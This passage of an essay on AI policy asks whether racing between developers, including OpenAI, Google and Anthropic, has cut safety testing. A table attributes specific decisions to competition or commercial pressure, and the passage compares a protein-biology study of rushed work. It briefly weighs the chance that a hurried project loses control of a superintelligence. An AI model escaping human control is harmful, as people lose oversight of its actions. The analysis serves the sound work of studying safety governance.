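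Talk of a race may also affect China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told her that this made life very difficult for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's impression, but one would expect a race to spread this way.

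### How could anyone show that competition was the cause?

One can separate the effects of competition from those of ordinary commercial pressure by asking whether the company would have made each decision without a rival. Commercial pressure would exist even without rivals, since a monopolist also wants revenue sooner.

| Decision | Best explanation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Founding OpenAI** | Competition | Google |
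| **Shorter testing at OpenAI** | Competition or commercial pressure | Mostly domestic |
| **Late safety reports** | Unclear | Domestic, if any |
| **OpenAI's competitor clause** | Competition | Domestic or foreign |
| **Google's change of policy on weapons** | Commercial pressure | China, as the stated reason |
| **Anthropic's weaker pause pledge** | Competition | Mostly domestic |
| **The pauses of July to September 2026** | Incidents, plus OpenAI's own rules for Astra | None |
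| **Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra** | Test results | None |
| **Pledges on evaluators** | Incidents and staff pressure, then competition | Domestic |

The evidence for these judgements varies in strength. The founders' emails are the most persuasive because the founders wrote them to each other, long before a court made them public. The reports about testing are weaker because they come from people who were unhappy enough to talk to a journalist. Companies' published explanations are weaker still, because a company looks better saying that competition forced its decision than saying that it wanted the money.

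Testing times from before and after competition increased also can't be compared directly. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while o3 built on methods that OpenAI had already released in o1. A smaller step might need less testing even if OpenAI had no rivals. Companies now release models far more often than in 2023, which leaves less time for each but gives them more chances to notice a problem before the next release.

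Economists have separated these causes in another field. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins, where the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished those structures faster but did worse work. To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to study, Hill and Stein also looked at scientists who had less to gain from being first. The drop in quality was much smaller among those scientists, which suggests that the race caused most of it.

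Nobody seems to have done a similar study for AI. It would need an independent measure of how carefully companies tested each model, and some developers with little reason to hurry, for comparison. There have been only a few dozen major releases, the companies control most of the information about them, and every frontier laboratory is in the race. The embedded evaluators could eventually provide the measure of testing if they recorded when testing began, what the testers asked for and what they didn't have time to do.

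Competition has probably made American developers less careful in some ways. The evidence so far doesn't show whether a hurried project would be three times as likely as a careful one to lose control of a superintelligence, as in the worked example, or only slightly more likely.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. If he is right, the US government could remove much of the competitive pressure without China's agreement by requiring every American developer to pause for testing for the same length of time, so that none would fall behind another. If China depends on following American progress as much as ChinaTalk estimates, a two-month pause would shorten the American lead by about one month. The White House accord imposes no such requirement, since it is voluntary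 and each company chooses its own auditor.
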